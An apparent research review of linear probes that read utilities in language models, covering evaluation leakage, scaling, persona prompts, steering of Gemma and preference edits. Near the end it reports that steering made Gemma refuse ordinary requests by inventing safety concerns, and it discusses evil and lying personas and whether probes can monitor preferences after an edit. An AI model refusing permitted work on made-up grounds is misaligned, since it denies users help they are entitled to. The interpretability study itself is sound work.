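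Testing on new pairs of outcomes that were already used in training is right for the ordinary Thurstonian fit, which cannot predict the utility of any other outcome, but it is a weak test of a probe. A probe with far more weights than there are outcomes can usually give each of the 500 outcomes exactly the mean it had in the ordinary fit. It could then predict the test pairs accurately and still be useless on an outcome outside the 500. Mazeika and colleagues do not say whether their test pairs shared outcomes with the training pairs.

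Kirin shows how much this kind of leakage can change a result. It is the third version of a study whose first version reported that a linear probe could pick the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. That first version took two rows of data from each pair of replies, the difference between their activations and the same difference with its sign reversed. It assigned rows to training and test data individually, so a row could land in the training set and its negation in the test set. A linear probe without a constant term gives a row and its negation exactly opposite scores, so if it had learned to classify the training row correctly, it was bound to get the test row right.

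The probe on single replies, by contrast, scored 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the other reply to the same request was in the training data with the opposite label. A probe that had learned to recognise the conversation therefore tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, which was always wrong. Version 1 presented this low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies, a claim Kirin has since withdrawn.

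Version 1 also used a larger, nonlinear evaluator that read both replies, and always tested it with the preferred reply first. The evaluator had become biased towards whichever reply came first, so this order inflated its score. In a rerun, it scored 94.9% with the preferred reply first, 19.2% with the order reversed, and 64.7% with the two orders averaged. A utility probe that reads one outcome at a time cannot have this bias, though the forced choices used to estimate its utilities can.

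Version 2 split the data by pair but cut off the end of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. After this cut, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs had identical inputs, though a few were already duplicates. The scoring counted every tie as an error, and giving ties half credit instead raises the score of the probe on differences from 56.5% to 60.6%.

| What Kirin measured | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Reason for the changes |
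|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the difference between replies | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% (last pass), 60.6% (all four passes) | Leakage in version 1, cut-off replies in version 2 |
| Linear probe labelling single replies | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% (last pass), 54.3% (all four passes) | Leakage in version 1 |
| Nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% | Preferred reply always first in version 1 |

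Version 2's linear probes used all four passes through the layers, so the fair comparison is with the second figure in each version 3 cell. Version 2's evaluator score came from a slightly different Ouro model, for which version 3 reports 65.0%. The corrected probe still beats a rule based on reply length and activation size, which gets 52.9%. These percentages are not comparable to the 77% for Gemma, because Kirin's probes predict what people preferred, while the Gemma probe predicts the model's own choices.

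To keep test outcomes out of training, a researcher can divide the outcomes before dividing the comparisons. If 100 of the 500 outcomes are reserved for testing and the 8,965 comparisons are spread evenly, about 5,700 comparisons will involve only the other 400 outcomes and can be used for training. About 360 will involve only reserved outcomes. The remaining 2,900 or so will pair a training outcome with a test outcome. These must stay out of training, and if they are used for testing, one of the two outcomes in each will already have appeared in training.

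With 360 test comparisons, an accuracy near 77% has a margin of error of at least four points either way. The researcher can narrow this margin by asking about more pairs, since 100 outcomes allow 4,950. Gilg and colleagues avoided the problem by testing on separate tasks with their own utilities.

Even when the training and test sets share no outcomes, they can still contain near-copies. The outcomes in *Utility Engineering* include "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000", and a probe trained on a few sums of money can estimate the utility of another without learning to predict the utility of unrelated outcomes, such as those involving kayaks. Putting all sums of money in the same set prevents this.

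When a probe trained before the edit is tested on the edited model, the test outcomes also need to be absent from the edit's training data. Otherwise, the probe's score may reflect changes specific to those texts and may not hold for outcomes outside that data.

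## How readability changes with model size and layer

Linear probes predict utilities more accurately in larger language models, and more accurately in middle and late layers than in the earliest ones. Mazeika and colleagues found both trends for the utilities of outcomes. They probed three chat models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, and recorded the test accuracy of each model's best layer. Accuracy was near chance in the smaller models and rose with size until it approached the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the models' choices.

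The probes' test error falls with depth in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, and is lower in the two larger models. The plot's error axis runs from 0.15 to 0.45, so if error means the share of pairs predicted wrongly, the probes were right on roughly 55% to 85% of pairs.

The paper gives no correlation between model size and probe accuracy. The correlation of 0.756 it reports is between scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities. The claims about probes did not change between the first version, from February 2025, and the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

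Mazeika and colleagues conclude that internal representations of utility emerge as models grow. They may be right, but three models are weak evidence, especially since each comes from a different Llama release and so they differ in training as well as size. Several other things also change with size, and each could raise a probe's score.

### Noisy utilities limit the score

Smaller models choose less consistently. The average confidence of a model's choices (90% if it picks the same outcome in 18 of 20 answers) has a correlation of 0.873 with its MMLU score. GPT-4o averages 90.3%. A simulated respondent that answers at random averages 58.7%, not 50%, because 20 coin flips rarely split evenly.

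Inconsistent choices make the probe's target noisy. Suppose a small model picks the kayak over the parrot 60% of the time. Twenty independent answers will still tie about 12% of the time and show a majority for the parrot about 13% of the time. When the majority favors the parrot, a probe that had captured the model's real preference would be marked wrong on that pair.

For correlations, a standard result from the theory of psychological tests gives the exact limit. Write the measured utility as $m = u + e$, where $u$ is the utility that endless questioning would give and $e$ is a random error, unrelated to $u$ and to the probe's prediction $s$. The reliability $R$ of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from $u$. Then

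$$\mathrm{corr}(s, m) = \mathrm{corr}(s, u)\,\sqrt{R} \;\le\; \sqrt{R}, \qquad R = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

If the reliability $R$ is 0.64, even a perfect probe reaches a correlation of only 0.8. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of 0.94 between two rounds of measurement on Gemma, which is an estimate of $R$.

Differences in the reliability of the utilities can make two equally good probes score differently. Suppose one probe scores 0.70 on a small model whose utilities have a reliability of 0.64, and another scores 0.85 on a large model whose utilities have a reliability of 0.94. Dividing each score by the square root of the reliability gives 0.88 in both cases. The same can happen within a single model if a preference edit makes its choices less consistent. A probe trained before the edit could then drop from 0.85 to 0.70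 even though it tracks the underlying utilities as well as before.

Noise at test time probably doesn't explain the whole trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. It also lowers the accuracy of the directly fitted utilities, so if it were the only problem, a small model's probe should be nearly as accurate as its direct fit. Instead, the gap is wide in small models and narrows with size. The plot of direct-fit accuracy starts at 65%, which suggests that even weak models had utilities that predicted a fair share of their choices, while the probes stayed near chance.

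Noise also harms the probe earlier, during training, because the probe learns from inaccurate utilities. Probes whose training labels are the same for every model help separate this effect from other effects of model size.

### Size helps even when the labels stay the same

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 base models to detect things like false statements, harmful requests and sycophancy. The labels came from the data, not from the models' own choices, so they were no noisier for small models than for large ones. They measured error as one minus the AUROC. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

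With a million labels, the error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the 72-billion one. For a model with $N$ billion parameters, the fitted law is

$$E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

so each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. In the other four model families the cut ranged from 7% to 24%. Since noisier targets cannot have caused this, size evidently helps linear probes in some other way.

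*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found a similar pattern for grammar. It tested 25 models on 67 sets of sentences and measured the share of sets on which a probe could distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. That share ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters, to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, and model size was its best predictor.

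These results weaken the noise explanation, but they also make the utility result less distinctive. If truth, harm and grammar all become easier to read in larger models, we would expect the same of almost any property that the text conveys, so the rise for utilities isn't evidence of something special about values.

Wu and Wei also found that larger models need fewer labels. Their formula for the error with $D$ labels is

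$$E(N,D) = E(N) + \left(0.5 - E(N)\right)\frac{B}{B + D\sqrt{N}}$$

where $B$ is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on true and false statements. The fraction is the part of the distance from chance to the best achievable error that the probe has yet to cover. With 400 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.54 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 0.60 for 8 billion and 0.72 for 70 billion. With a million labels the same models reach 0.85, 0.90 and 0.94.

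That matters for a study with only 500 outcomes. If a probe performs near chance on a 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers may have had too few outcomes to find the direction, even if the model does represent utility linearly. The exact numbers don't apply here because they describe a probe that reads all layers at once, and a probe on a single layer needs fewer labels. A utility fitted to dozens of comparisons also contains more information than one true-or-false label. The general pattern probably still applies, and Mazeika and colleagues could have tested it by training probes on increasing numbers of outcomes.

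### Other explanations for the rise

Larger models have wider activations. Each token's activation has 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, so the larger model's probe has four times as many weights. To test whether this explains any advantage in accuracy, a researcher could compress the larger model's activations to 2,048 numbers with a random projection and refit the probe. If accuracy stayed about the same, the extra width would not explain the advantage.

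Larger models also represent the content of a text better. A probe can only assign different utilities to a 10% fall in poverty and a 10% rise if the activations distinguish them, and a small model's activations may not do so clearly. Larger models' utilities may also be easier to predict from content. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. If large models converge on a ranking that is common in human writing, a text encoder might predict it well too. A text-encoder baseline for each of the three Llama models would show how much of the rise in readability remains after accounting for this predictability.

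A more direct test would be to predict one model's utilities from another model's activations. If the 70-billion-parameter model's activations predicted the 1-billion-parameter model's utilities better than the small model's own activations did, the weakness would be in the small model's activations rather than its utilities.

Finally, Mazeika and colleagues report the highest test accuracy across layers. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the reported accuracy, though probably only slightly, and this could favour larger models because they have more layers to choose from (80 in Llama-3.3-70B, 16 in Llama-3.2-1B). *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured this bias for probes that read the letters of words. The best test score exceeded the score of a layer chosen on separate data by 0.001 to 0.019, and the gap did not generally grow with model depth. Neighbouring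 layers hold similar activations, so 80 layers give fewer than 80 independent chances at a high score. The bias could be larger with only 100 test outcomes, but it is unlikely to raise a probe's accuracy from near chance to near that of the direct fit.

Readability probably rises with model size, but the cause is unsettled. It could be clearer utilities, clearer representations of content, enough data to find the direction, or all three.

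### Where in the network a probe works best

Gilg and colleagues examined depth in more detail, though they studied utilities for tasks and worked mainly with one model. They fitted probes at 20 of Gemma-3-27B's 62 layers. The probes' predictions already correlated with the utilities at about 0.6 at layer 2. The correlation rose smoothly, levelled off between layers 26 and 35, and then declined slowly. At the end-of-turn token, it peaked at 0.825 at layer 32.

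A layer-2 activation has had very little processing, so its score of 0.6 probably reflects vocabulary and topic more than evaluation. The first layer with a decent score may therefore not be where utility appears. Gilg and colleagues saw utility concentrate gradually over the first half of the network, with no single layer where it appeared.

The broad plateau is common. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probed three models for truthfulness and two other concepts, and accuracy varied little from three-eighths of the depth onward. The best layer still differs between models. For Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues found the best of their sampled layers at 79% of the depth, compared with about half in Gemma.

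Similar scores at two layers don't show that the probes use the same direction. Gilg and colleagues compared the weight vectors by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_a, w_b) = \frac{w_a^\top w_b}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Probes from layers 29 to 59 had similarities of at least 0.5 with each other, and at least 0.8 between adjacent sampled layers. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to them. When the researchers removed one of the five task datasets and refitted the layer-32 probe, its similarity to the original was between 0.71 and 0.96, so a change in the training items alone can moderately change a probe's direction.

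They then ran each probe on the activations of every other layer. From about layer 26 onward, a probe trained on one layer predicted utilities well at any other layer in that range. Probes transferred poorly between early and late layers in either direction.

A probe can transfer at all because layers only add to the residual stream. For a later layer $k$,

$$w^\top h_k = w^\top h_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell+1}^{k} w^\top \Delta_j$$

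where $\Delta_j$ is the update from layer $j$. The old reading survives as long as later updates add little along $w$, or add something that agrees with it. Between the early and late layers of Gemma, the updates evidently changed too much for that.

### The best layer for steering

In Gemma, steering with a probe's direction shifts the model's choices most at layer 23, nine layers before the layer where probes read utilities best. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe at each of 20 layers and steered with it at the same layer. The effect rose sharply from layer 17, was concentrated between layers 17 and 26, and collapsed above layer 35.

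Another experiment suggests why. The researchers took the end-of-turn activation from a prompt with the two tasks in one order and pasted it into the same prompt with the tasks reversed. If that activation stores the choice, the model should pick the other task. Pasting at a single layer had almost no effect up to layer 24. Between layers 28 and 34, it changed more than half of the choices, and at layer 35 it again had almost no effect.

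Together, the experiments suggest that the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens in layers 17 to 26, gathers the result at the end-of-turn token, and uses it by about layer 35. In later layers, a probe can still read the utilities, but changing them there is too late because the model has already used them. This account is tentative, and it comes from prompts with two tasks, while the probe reads one task at a time.

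Even at layer 23, Gemma's choices don't depend only on the probe's direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed that direction from every token, Gemma made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs. The information that drives the choice is probably spread over other directions as well.

In work on other concepts, the best layers for probing and steering also differ, but the size and direction of the gap vary. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the best layer for probing was the last of 28, and the best for steering was seven layers earlier. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the best layer for steering came after the best layer for probing.

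Wang and colleagues report that steering at the better layers was about 26 times as strong as steering at the last layer, but this compares four layers steered together with one layer steered alone. Steering only at layer 18, a middle layer, was about seven times as strong as steering at the last, with an error range that just reached zero. They also describe the best steering depth, between 48% and 74% of the network, as the same across architectures, but Gemma's layer 23 is at about 37%.

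The training objective may affect whether a model is easiest to steer at the layer where probes work best. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) compared two small diffusion language models with the same architecture but different training objectives. Diffusion models produce text by refining all of it in steps rather than word by word. One model was easiest to steer just before the layer where probes worked best, while the other had no such gap.

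An accurate probe doesn't guarantee that steering will work at any layer. On Qwen-3.5-122B, Gilg and colleagues found a probe correlation of 0.946, higher than Gemma's, but steering barely changed the model's choices at any of the six layers they tried. The test used only ten pairs, and the model routes each token through a small part of its weights, which may make steering at a single layer less effective.

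### Choosing a layer before an edit

A researcher who plans to reuse a probe after a preference edit has to consider which layers the edit changes, as well as the test score, when choosing the probe's layer. An activation depends only on the weights up to its layer. If training changes only layers 24 and above, a probe at layer 23 will give the same readings on the same text, however much the model's choices change. The researcher could then mistake an effect of the probe's position for a preserved preference. A probe at layer 32 could detect changes made in any layer below it.

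In Gemma, probes can still read utilities after layer 35, although changing the end-of-turn activation there no longer affects the choice. If a probe finds the utilities from before the edit in these very late layers, they may have no influence on the answer.

It therefore makes sense to use one layer from the reading plateau and one from the range where steering works, and to choose each by its own test. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for other behaviours, choosing a single layer for detection by its accuracy and a block of five neighbouring layers for steering by their measured effect on the output.

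The researcher should make both choices on the original model, using outcomes excluded from the final test, and then keep them fixed. If the researcher searches all layers of the edited model for the best match to the new utilities, some layer may match fairly well by chance, and the same search could also find a layer that matches the old utilities. Reporting the full curve across layers avoids this problem.

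Testing a probe on nearby layers can help explain why it fails after an edit. Suppose a probe trained on layer 32 of the original model loses accuracy on the edited model. If it recovers at layer 36 of the edited model, the edit may have changed where the information becomes readable without removing it. Running the same probe on nearby layers of the original model shows how much accuracy it can lose from a modest change in the activations.

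Gemma's layer numbers may not hold for other models. Mazeika and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and they report no steering test with their probes. Anyone repeating that edit would first have to run both sweeps on this model. Their probe would also be weaker than one trained on a 70-billion-parameter model, which would make it harder to distinguish a change in its readings from noise.

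## Whether the probe follows preferences changed by a prompt

A prompt can change a language model's preferences without changing its weights. Gemma picks tasks about cheese more often when the system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) includes the sentence "You adore cheese". This is an easier test for a probe than a preference edit. The same network produces the activations with and without that sentence, and the new preference is written in the prompt, so attention can carry it to the token whose activations the probe reads.

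A probe that reads only the content of the task would still fail, because a request for a cheese recipe has the same wording whether or not the system prompt praises cheese. The experiments by Gilg and colleagues below all use tasks or statements, not outcomes.

### Cheese and biographies

The researchers chose eight subjects that were not topics in the probe's training data, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. For each subject they wrote one system prompt in favour and one against, and six tasks about it. They then compared two changes for every task:

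$$\Delta_{\text{choice}} = P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{prompt}) - P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{no prompt}), \qquad \Delta_{\text{probe}} = w^\top\left(h_{\text{prompt}} - h_{\text{no prompt}}\right)$$

The two changes correlated at about 0.95 on Gemma for tasks about the subject named in the prompt, and Gilg and colleagues report that the result replicates on Qwen. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* gives a correlation of 0.65 across all tasks, most of which were unrelated to the prompt.

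The correlation of 0.95 is easier to reach than it looks, because half the prompts push choices up and half push them down. If the favourable prompts raised the probability of choosing a task by 0.4 on average, the hostile ones lowered it by 0.4, and the standard deviation within each group was 0.13, a probe that predicted only the direction of each change, and not its size, would reach 0.95.

The earlier write-up also reports a harder test, which covers the whole ranking. It measured Gemma's choices again under each system prompt and fitted new utilities, which correlated with the default ones at only 0.11. The probe, trained without any system prompt, gave predictions that correlated with the new utilities at 0.63 and got 66% of pairs right. It scored 0.86 and 77% on the default preferences, so it followed the change but with a clear loss of accuracy.

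Gilg and colleagues also tested prompts that set two preferences against each other. For example, one system prompt might say that the model loves cheese and finds maths tedious, another might say the reverse, and the task might be a maths problem about cheese. The two prompts use nearly the same words, so a probe that only reacted to enthusiastic language could not distinguish them. Changes in the probe's output correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88 on the tasks concerned, compared with 0.86 for prompts that named only the subject.

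The most fine-grained manipulation changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. In one version, for example, the last sentence described a person fascinated by TED talks on AI, and in another the person found them painfully dull. The researchers compared the two versions on 50 tasks, one of which matched the altered interest. On Gemma, the probe ranked that task first in 36 of 40 comparisons, when about one would be expected by chance. In the other four, the task came second, behind a similar one. On Qwen, the probe ranked the matching task first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same maths problem.

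These results rule out a probe that uses only the task, but not one that combines the task with the sentiment of the system prompt in some shallow way, as a text encoder might if given both. Gilg and colleagues report no text-encoder baseline for the cheese and biography tests, but they do report one for the next test.

### A persona that prefers harm

The evil persona is a system prompt that casts the model as Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive tasks disgusting. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests and had a language model rewrite each as a benign request on the same topic. They followed each request with a ready-made reply that fulfilled it, then read the probe at the end of the reply.

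With no system prompt, Gemma's probe scored harmful conversations an average of 4.52 points below their benign counterparts. Under the evil persona, it scored the harmful conversations 1.15 points above the benign ones. For a probe on the text encoder's vectors for the same conversations, the persona shrank the gap by about two thirds, from −3.23 to −1.01, but the probe still ranked benign above harmful.

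The researchers also tested Aura, a character that believes it has subjective experience but has no preference for harm, to check whether any elaborate persona would distort the probe's readings. With Aura, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

The evil persona cleanly reversed the gap only on Gemma at the end of the assistant's reply. It narrowed the gap without reversing it on Qwen at the end of the reply, and on both models at the end of the user's message. A researcher who tested only Qwen would have concluded that the probe partly follows the persona.

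Results were similarly uneven for true and false statements and for political statements. On Gemma, the probe normally scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations above false ones when it read the user's message, but under a prompt describing a compulsive liar the difference became −1.84. The effects on Qwen were smaller. For political statements, the preference for one side reversed cleanly between a Democratic and a Republican persona on Qwen, but only weakened on Gemma. The text encoder's reading of true and false statements also reversed when the prompt ordered the model to lie. A reversal is therefore strong evidence about the model's internals only where the encoder does not reproduce it, and the harm result on Gemma is the clearest such case.

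### Seven personas and the right baseline

Gilg and colleagues next asked how well a probe trained on one persona predicts the preferences of another. They started with 15 persona prompts, measured Gemma's utilities under each, grouped personas with similar utilities and mostly picked one from each group. The final set has seven members:

- the default Assistant, which has no system prompt
- Aura
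- a mathematician
- a strategist who wants influence
- a contrarian who avoids the obvious choice
- a slacker who avoids effort
- the evil persona

The researchers fitted utilities for each persona on the same 6,000 tasks and trained a separate probe on each persona's activations. They then applied every probe to the activations of the other six personas, which gives 42 combinations.

A raw score in this grid is hard to interpret. The mathematician's and the strategist's utilities correlate at 0.51, so a probe that perfectly reproduced the mathematician's utilities under the strategist's prompt would still score 0.51 on the strategist. This correlation between the training persona's utilities and the target persona's is called the utility-correlation baseline. Only a score above it suggests that the probe tracks something about the new preferences.

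The probes beat their baselines in all 42 combinations. The probe trained on the Assistant reached +0.243 on the evil persona, against a baseline of −0.146. That baseline is negative because the two personas' utilities are slightly negatively correlated.

Gilg and colleagues treat the baseline as an upper limit for a probe that only predicts the old utilities. For a probe that predicts them imperfectly, it isn't quite a limit. Write $\hat{u}$ for the predictions, $u_T$ for the training persona's utilities and $u_E$ for the target's. With $a = \mathrm{corr}(\hat{u}, u_T)$ and $\rho = \mathrm{corr}(u_T, u_E)$, the algebra of correlations gives

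$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat{u}, u_E) = a\rho + k\sqrt{1-a^2}\,\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

Here $k$ is the partial correlation between the predictions and the target's utilities, controlling for the training persona's utilities. If the probe's errors are pure noise, $k$ is 0 and the score is $a\rho$, which is closer to zero than the baseline.

A probe that output random numbers would score about 0 on the evil persona, which already beats the negative baseline of −0.146. The real probe's positive score of 0.243 is more informative. Suppose the Assistant probe ignored the evil prompt and gave the same predictions as before, which correlate with the Assistant's utilities at 0.867. To reach 0.243, $k$ would have to be 0.75, meaning that the probe's errors about the Assistant closely matched the evil persona's preferences, which is hard to believe.

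A small margin over a positive baseline is weaker evidence that the probe follows the prompt. The probe may capture broad likes that most personas share and miss quirks of the training persona, which would make $k$ positive even if the probe didn't respond to the prompt. A researcher could check this by scoring the same tasks without the target's system prompt and correlating those predictions with the target's utilities. Any increase in the correlation when the prompt is present would then come from the prompt.

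The evil result also calls for caution because a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the persona's utilities. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a correlation of −0.16 for a sadist persona with the same name and much the same description, using a probe at layer 31 and a neighbouring token. Modest changes in the set-up may be enough to change the sign.

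A probe's accuracy on its own persona was a poor predictor of how well it transferred to other personas. The contrarian probe was the least accurate on its own persona and the best on the others, while the slacker probe was the most accurate on its own and the worst on the others. Transfer between two personas also depended on which one the probe was trained on. The median difference between the two directions was 0.19 across pairs of personas, and the difference for evil and the mathematician was 0.45.

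### Each probe leans towards its training persona

A transferred probe can beat the baseline and still match the preferences of the persona it was trained on more closely than those of the target persona, whose activations it is reading. Gilg and colleagues examined the 30 persona combinations that leave out the Assistant. On average, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the target persona's utilities and at 0.674 with the training persona's.

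The researchers considered whether a permanent Assistant underlies every persona and biases the probe's predictions towards its own utilities. The predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at only 0.375. After accounting for the target's utilities, the correlations were 0.672 for the training persona and 0.293 for the Assistant. Several other personas matched the remaining variation in the predictions about as well as the Assistant did, and the mathematician matched it slightly better, so the Assistant has no special influence.

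I would expect this lean to cause misreadings after a preference edit if nobody allowed for it.

The probe trained on the slacker persona is biased towards the slacker's ranking even when Gemma is playing the evil persona. There is no reason to expect a model playing a sadist to keep a slacker's preferences in the background, so the bias must come largely from the probe. Therefore, if an old probe still partly reproduces the old utilities on an edited model, this is only weak evidence that the model has kept them.

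### Steering the choice

To steer Gemma's choice between two tasks, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the layer 23 activations at one task's tokens and subtracted it at the other's. They scaled the direction to a fraction of the average activation norm.

Gemma picked a task about 1% of the time with a 6% push against it, and about 99% of the time with a 6% push in its favour. Pushes of the same size in random directions had no effect. Pushing on only one of the two tasks shifted Gemma's choices roughly half as much.

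The direction from the Assistant's probe also affected choices under the six other personas. On average, it raised the chance of picking the favoured task from about 5% to about 95%, with increases for individual personas ranging from 81 to 96 percentage points. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the transfer scores, because the same direction affects choices under personas with quite different preferences.

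The researchers set the 6% limit after seeing the results, and 38 of the 150 test pairs included a task from the pairs they had used to choose the layer. Neither is likely to matter much with effects this large. The earlier write-up reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma's choice was already uncertain.

In the small pilot on Qwen, the largest swing at a push of 5% was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. Pushes up to 40 times as large produced swings between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady increase. There is therefore no good causal evidence yet that Qwen uses what its probe reads.

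### Preference or compliance with the prompt

The prompt "You adore cheese" changes both which tasks the model picks and which tasks fit the prompt. A probe that measured how well a task or reply complies with the prompt could therefore pass all the prediction tests above. This would not be apparent from its training data, because the tasks came with no system prompt and the Assistant largely prefers what its developers trained it to treat as appropriate.

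Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, analyses the extreme form of this problem, in which two labels agree on every training example. We can tell which label a probe trained on such data measures only by testing it where the labels disagree. For utility probes, the labels probably do not agree on every example, but the difficulty is similar.

An experiment on the same Gemma model gives some independent support to the compliance reading. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to separate factual from non-factual answers, and ethical from unethical ones. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, both probes' outputs reversed. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such probes may track the behaviour the model treats as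 correct, which is normally also factual or ethical.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model took on the identity in every sampled answer, but a truth probe's scores for false claims the character would have believed changed little. A utility probe that reverses under a lying persona therefore seems to measure something more closely tied to the role than a truth probe does. The comparison is loose because the models differ and playing Darwin is not the same as being told to answer falsely.

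Gilg and colleagues use steering results from open-ended conversation to argue against the compliance interpretation. Steering Gemma strongly down the direction made it refuse ordinary requests by inventing safety concerns. Steering it strongly up also led to refusals, with Gemma treating the work as beneath it. They conclude that the direction represents a favourable or unfavourable stance rather than a fixed tendency to comply.

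This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the probe measures willingness to do what the user asks, but it is less convincing against the idea that the probe measures fit with the current role. In the same kind of experiment, steering upward along the probe's direction made the evil persona more evil and left the Assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale, as we would expect if the direction amplified whatever the role called for. A better test would separate preference from fit with the role, for example by telling a model that it adores cheese but must pick the task it likes less.

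Both interpretations predict the same choices under a prompt, so the distinction matters much more for a preference edit, where the new preference is in the weights and the prompt contains no sentence about cheese for the probe to detect.

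## What a preference edit trains, and what a fixed probe can see of it

A preference edit changes the model's weights but not the text of an outcome such as "You receive a kayak". The output of a probe trained before the edit therefore depends on how the new weights affect the activation for that outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make the same forced choices as a simulated citizens' assembly. They report no probe readings from the edited model, but they describe the training in enough detail to work out what a probe fitted before the edit could detect afterwards.

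### The simulated assembly

A real citizens' assembly brings together people picked by lot, who discuss an issue and try to agree. The simulated one is closer to an opinion poll. For each question, Mazeika and colleagues drew six citizen profiles from the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey, with details such as age, occupation, household income and state of residence. They made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal chances. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then played each citizen and cast one vote. The procedure has no discussion step, so the target for a question is simply the share of votes for the first outcome:

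$$p = \frac{\text{votes for } o_1}{6}$$

Six votes are a small sample. If 60% of such citizens would pick the kayak over the parrot, a sample of six would give the kayak a majority only 54% of the time. The vote would be tied 28% of the time, and the parrot would win the other 18%. Even a model that had learned the citizens' preferences perfectly would therefore disagree with some of the recorded majorities. The paper doesn't explain how ties are scored.

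The instructions to the citizens are also lopsided, because Democrats must not assume far-left ideologies and Republicans must not assume moderate ones. This presumably moves the target to the right of where neutral instructions would put it. Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because language models stand in for people. For the question about probes, it matters only that the assembly's preferences differ from the model's own.

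### Two losses

The training minimises the sum of two terms. The first is a cross-entropy on the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{utility}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-p \log P_\theta(o_1 \mid q) - (1-p)\log P_\theta(o_2 \mid q)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the forced-choice question, and $P_\theta(o_1 \mid q)$ is the probability that the model answers with the first outcome's letter. Suppose four of the six citizens pick the kayak. A model that gives the kayak's letter a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.84 on this question. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5, and it reaches its minimum of 0.64 at two thirds, the share of the assembly that picked the kayak. The loss therefore trains how firmly the model chooses as well as which outcome it picks, so editing may widen or narrow the gaps between the model's utilities even where their order stays the same.

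The second term discourages changes to the model's internal states on ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\lVert h^{\ell}_{\theta}(x) - h^{\ell}_{\theta_0}(x)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

This term is the squared distance between the activations of the model in training ($\theta$) and those of the original ($\theta_0$), summed over all layers. The text $x$ comes from Magpie-Pro-300k, a large set of synthetic instructions and replies. Mazeika and colleagues added the term to preserve the model's general language ability.

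The method's stated aim is to reshape the preferences beneath the model's behaviour, but neither loss term does this directly. The first depends only on the answer letter. The second is the only one that involves internal states, and it penalises changes to them. Learning the new preferences may still change what the model represents about an outcome, but the losses do not require it.

One part of the network stayed fixed. The output head, the matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token, took no part in the training. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ are its rows for the two letters, and $z$ is the final activation (after a last rescaling) at the point where the answer begins, then

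$$\log \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = (v_A - v_B)^\top z$$

With $v_A$ and $v_B$ fixed, the model can change its answer only if $z$ changes, so the edit must alter what the network computes before its output head on comparison prompts. But $z$ is computed at a token that comes after both options, while the utility probe reads the activation for an outcome presented without a second option or a question. The equation does not require that activation to change too.

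### What the edit did to the answers

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model for two passes over 10,196 questions and tested it on another 2,550. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

The original model already agreed with the assembly on 73.2% of the questions, so most of its choices did not need to change. The edited model agrees on 90.6%. If every question has a clear majority, the edit reversed at least 17.4% of the answers, which is the net gain. It reversed at most 36.2%, which would happen if it corrected all of the original model's errors (26.8%) and all of the edited model's errors (9.4%) were new. A probe that still reproduced every one of the original model's choices would therefore match the edited model on between 64% and 83% of these questions.

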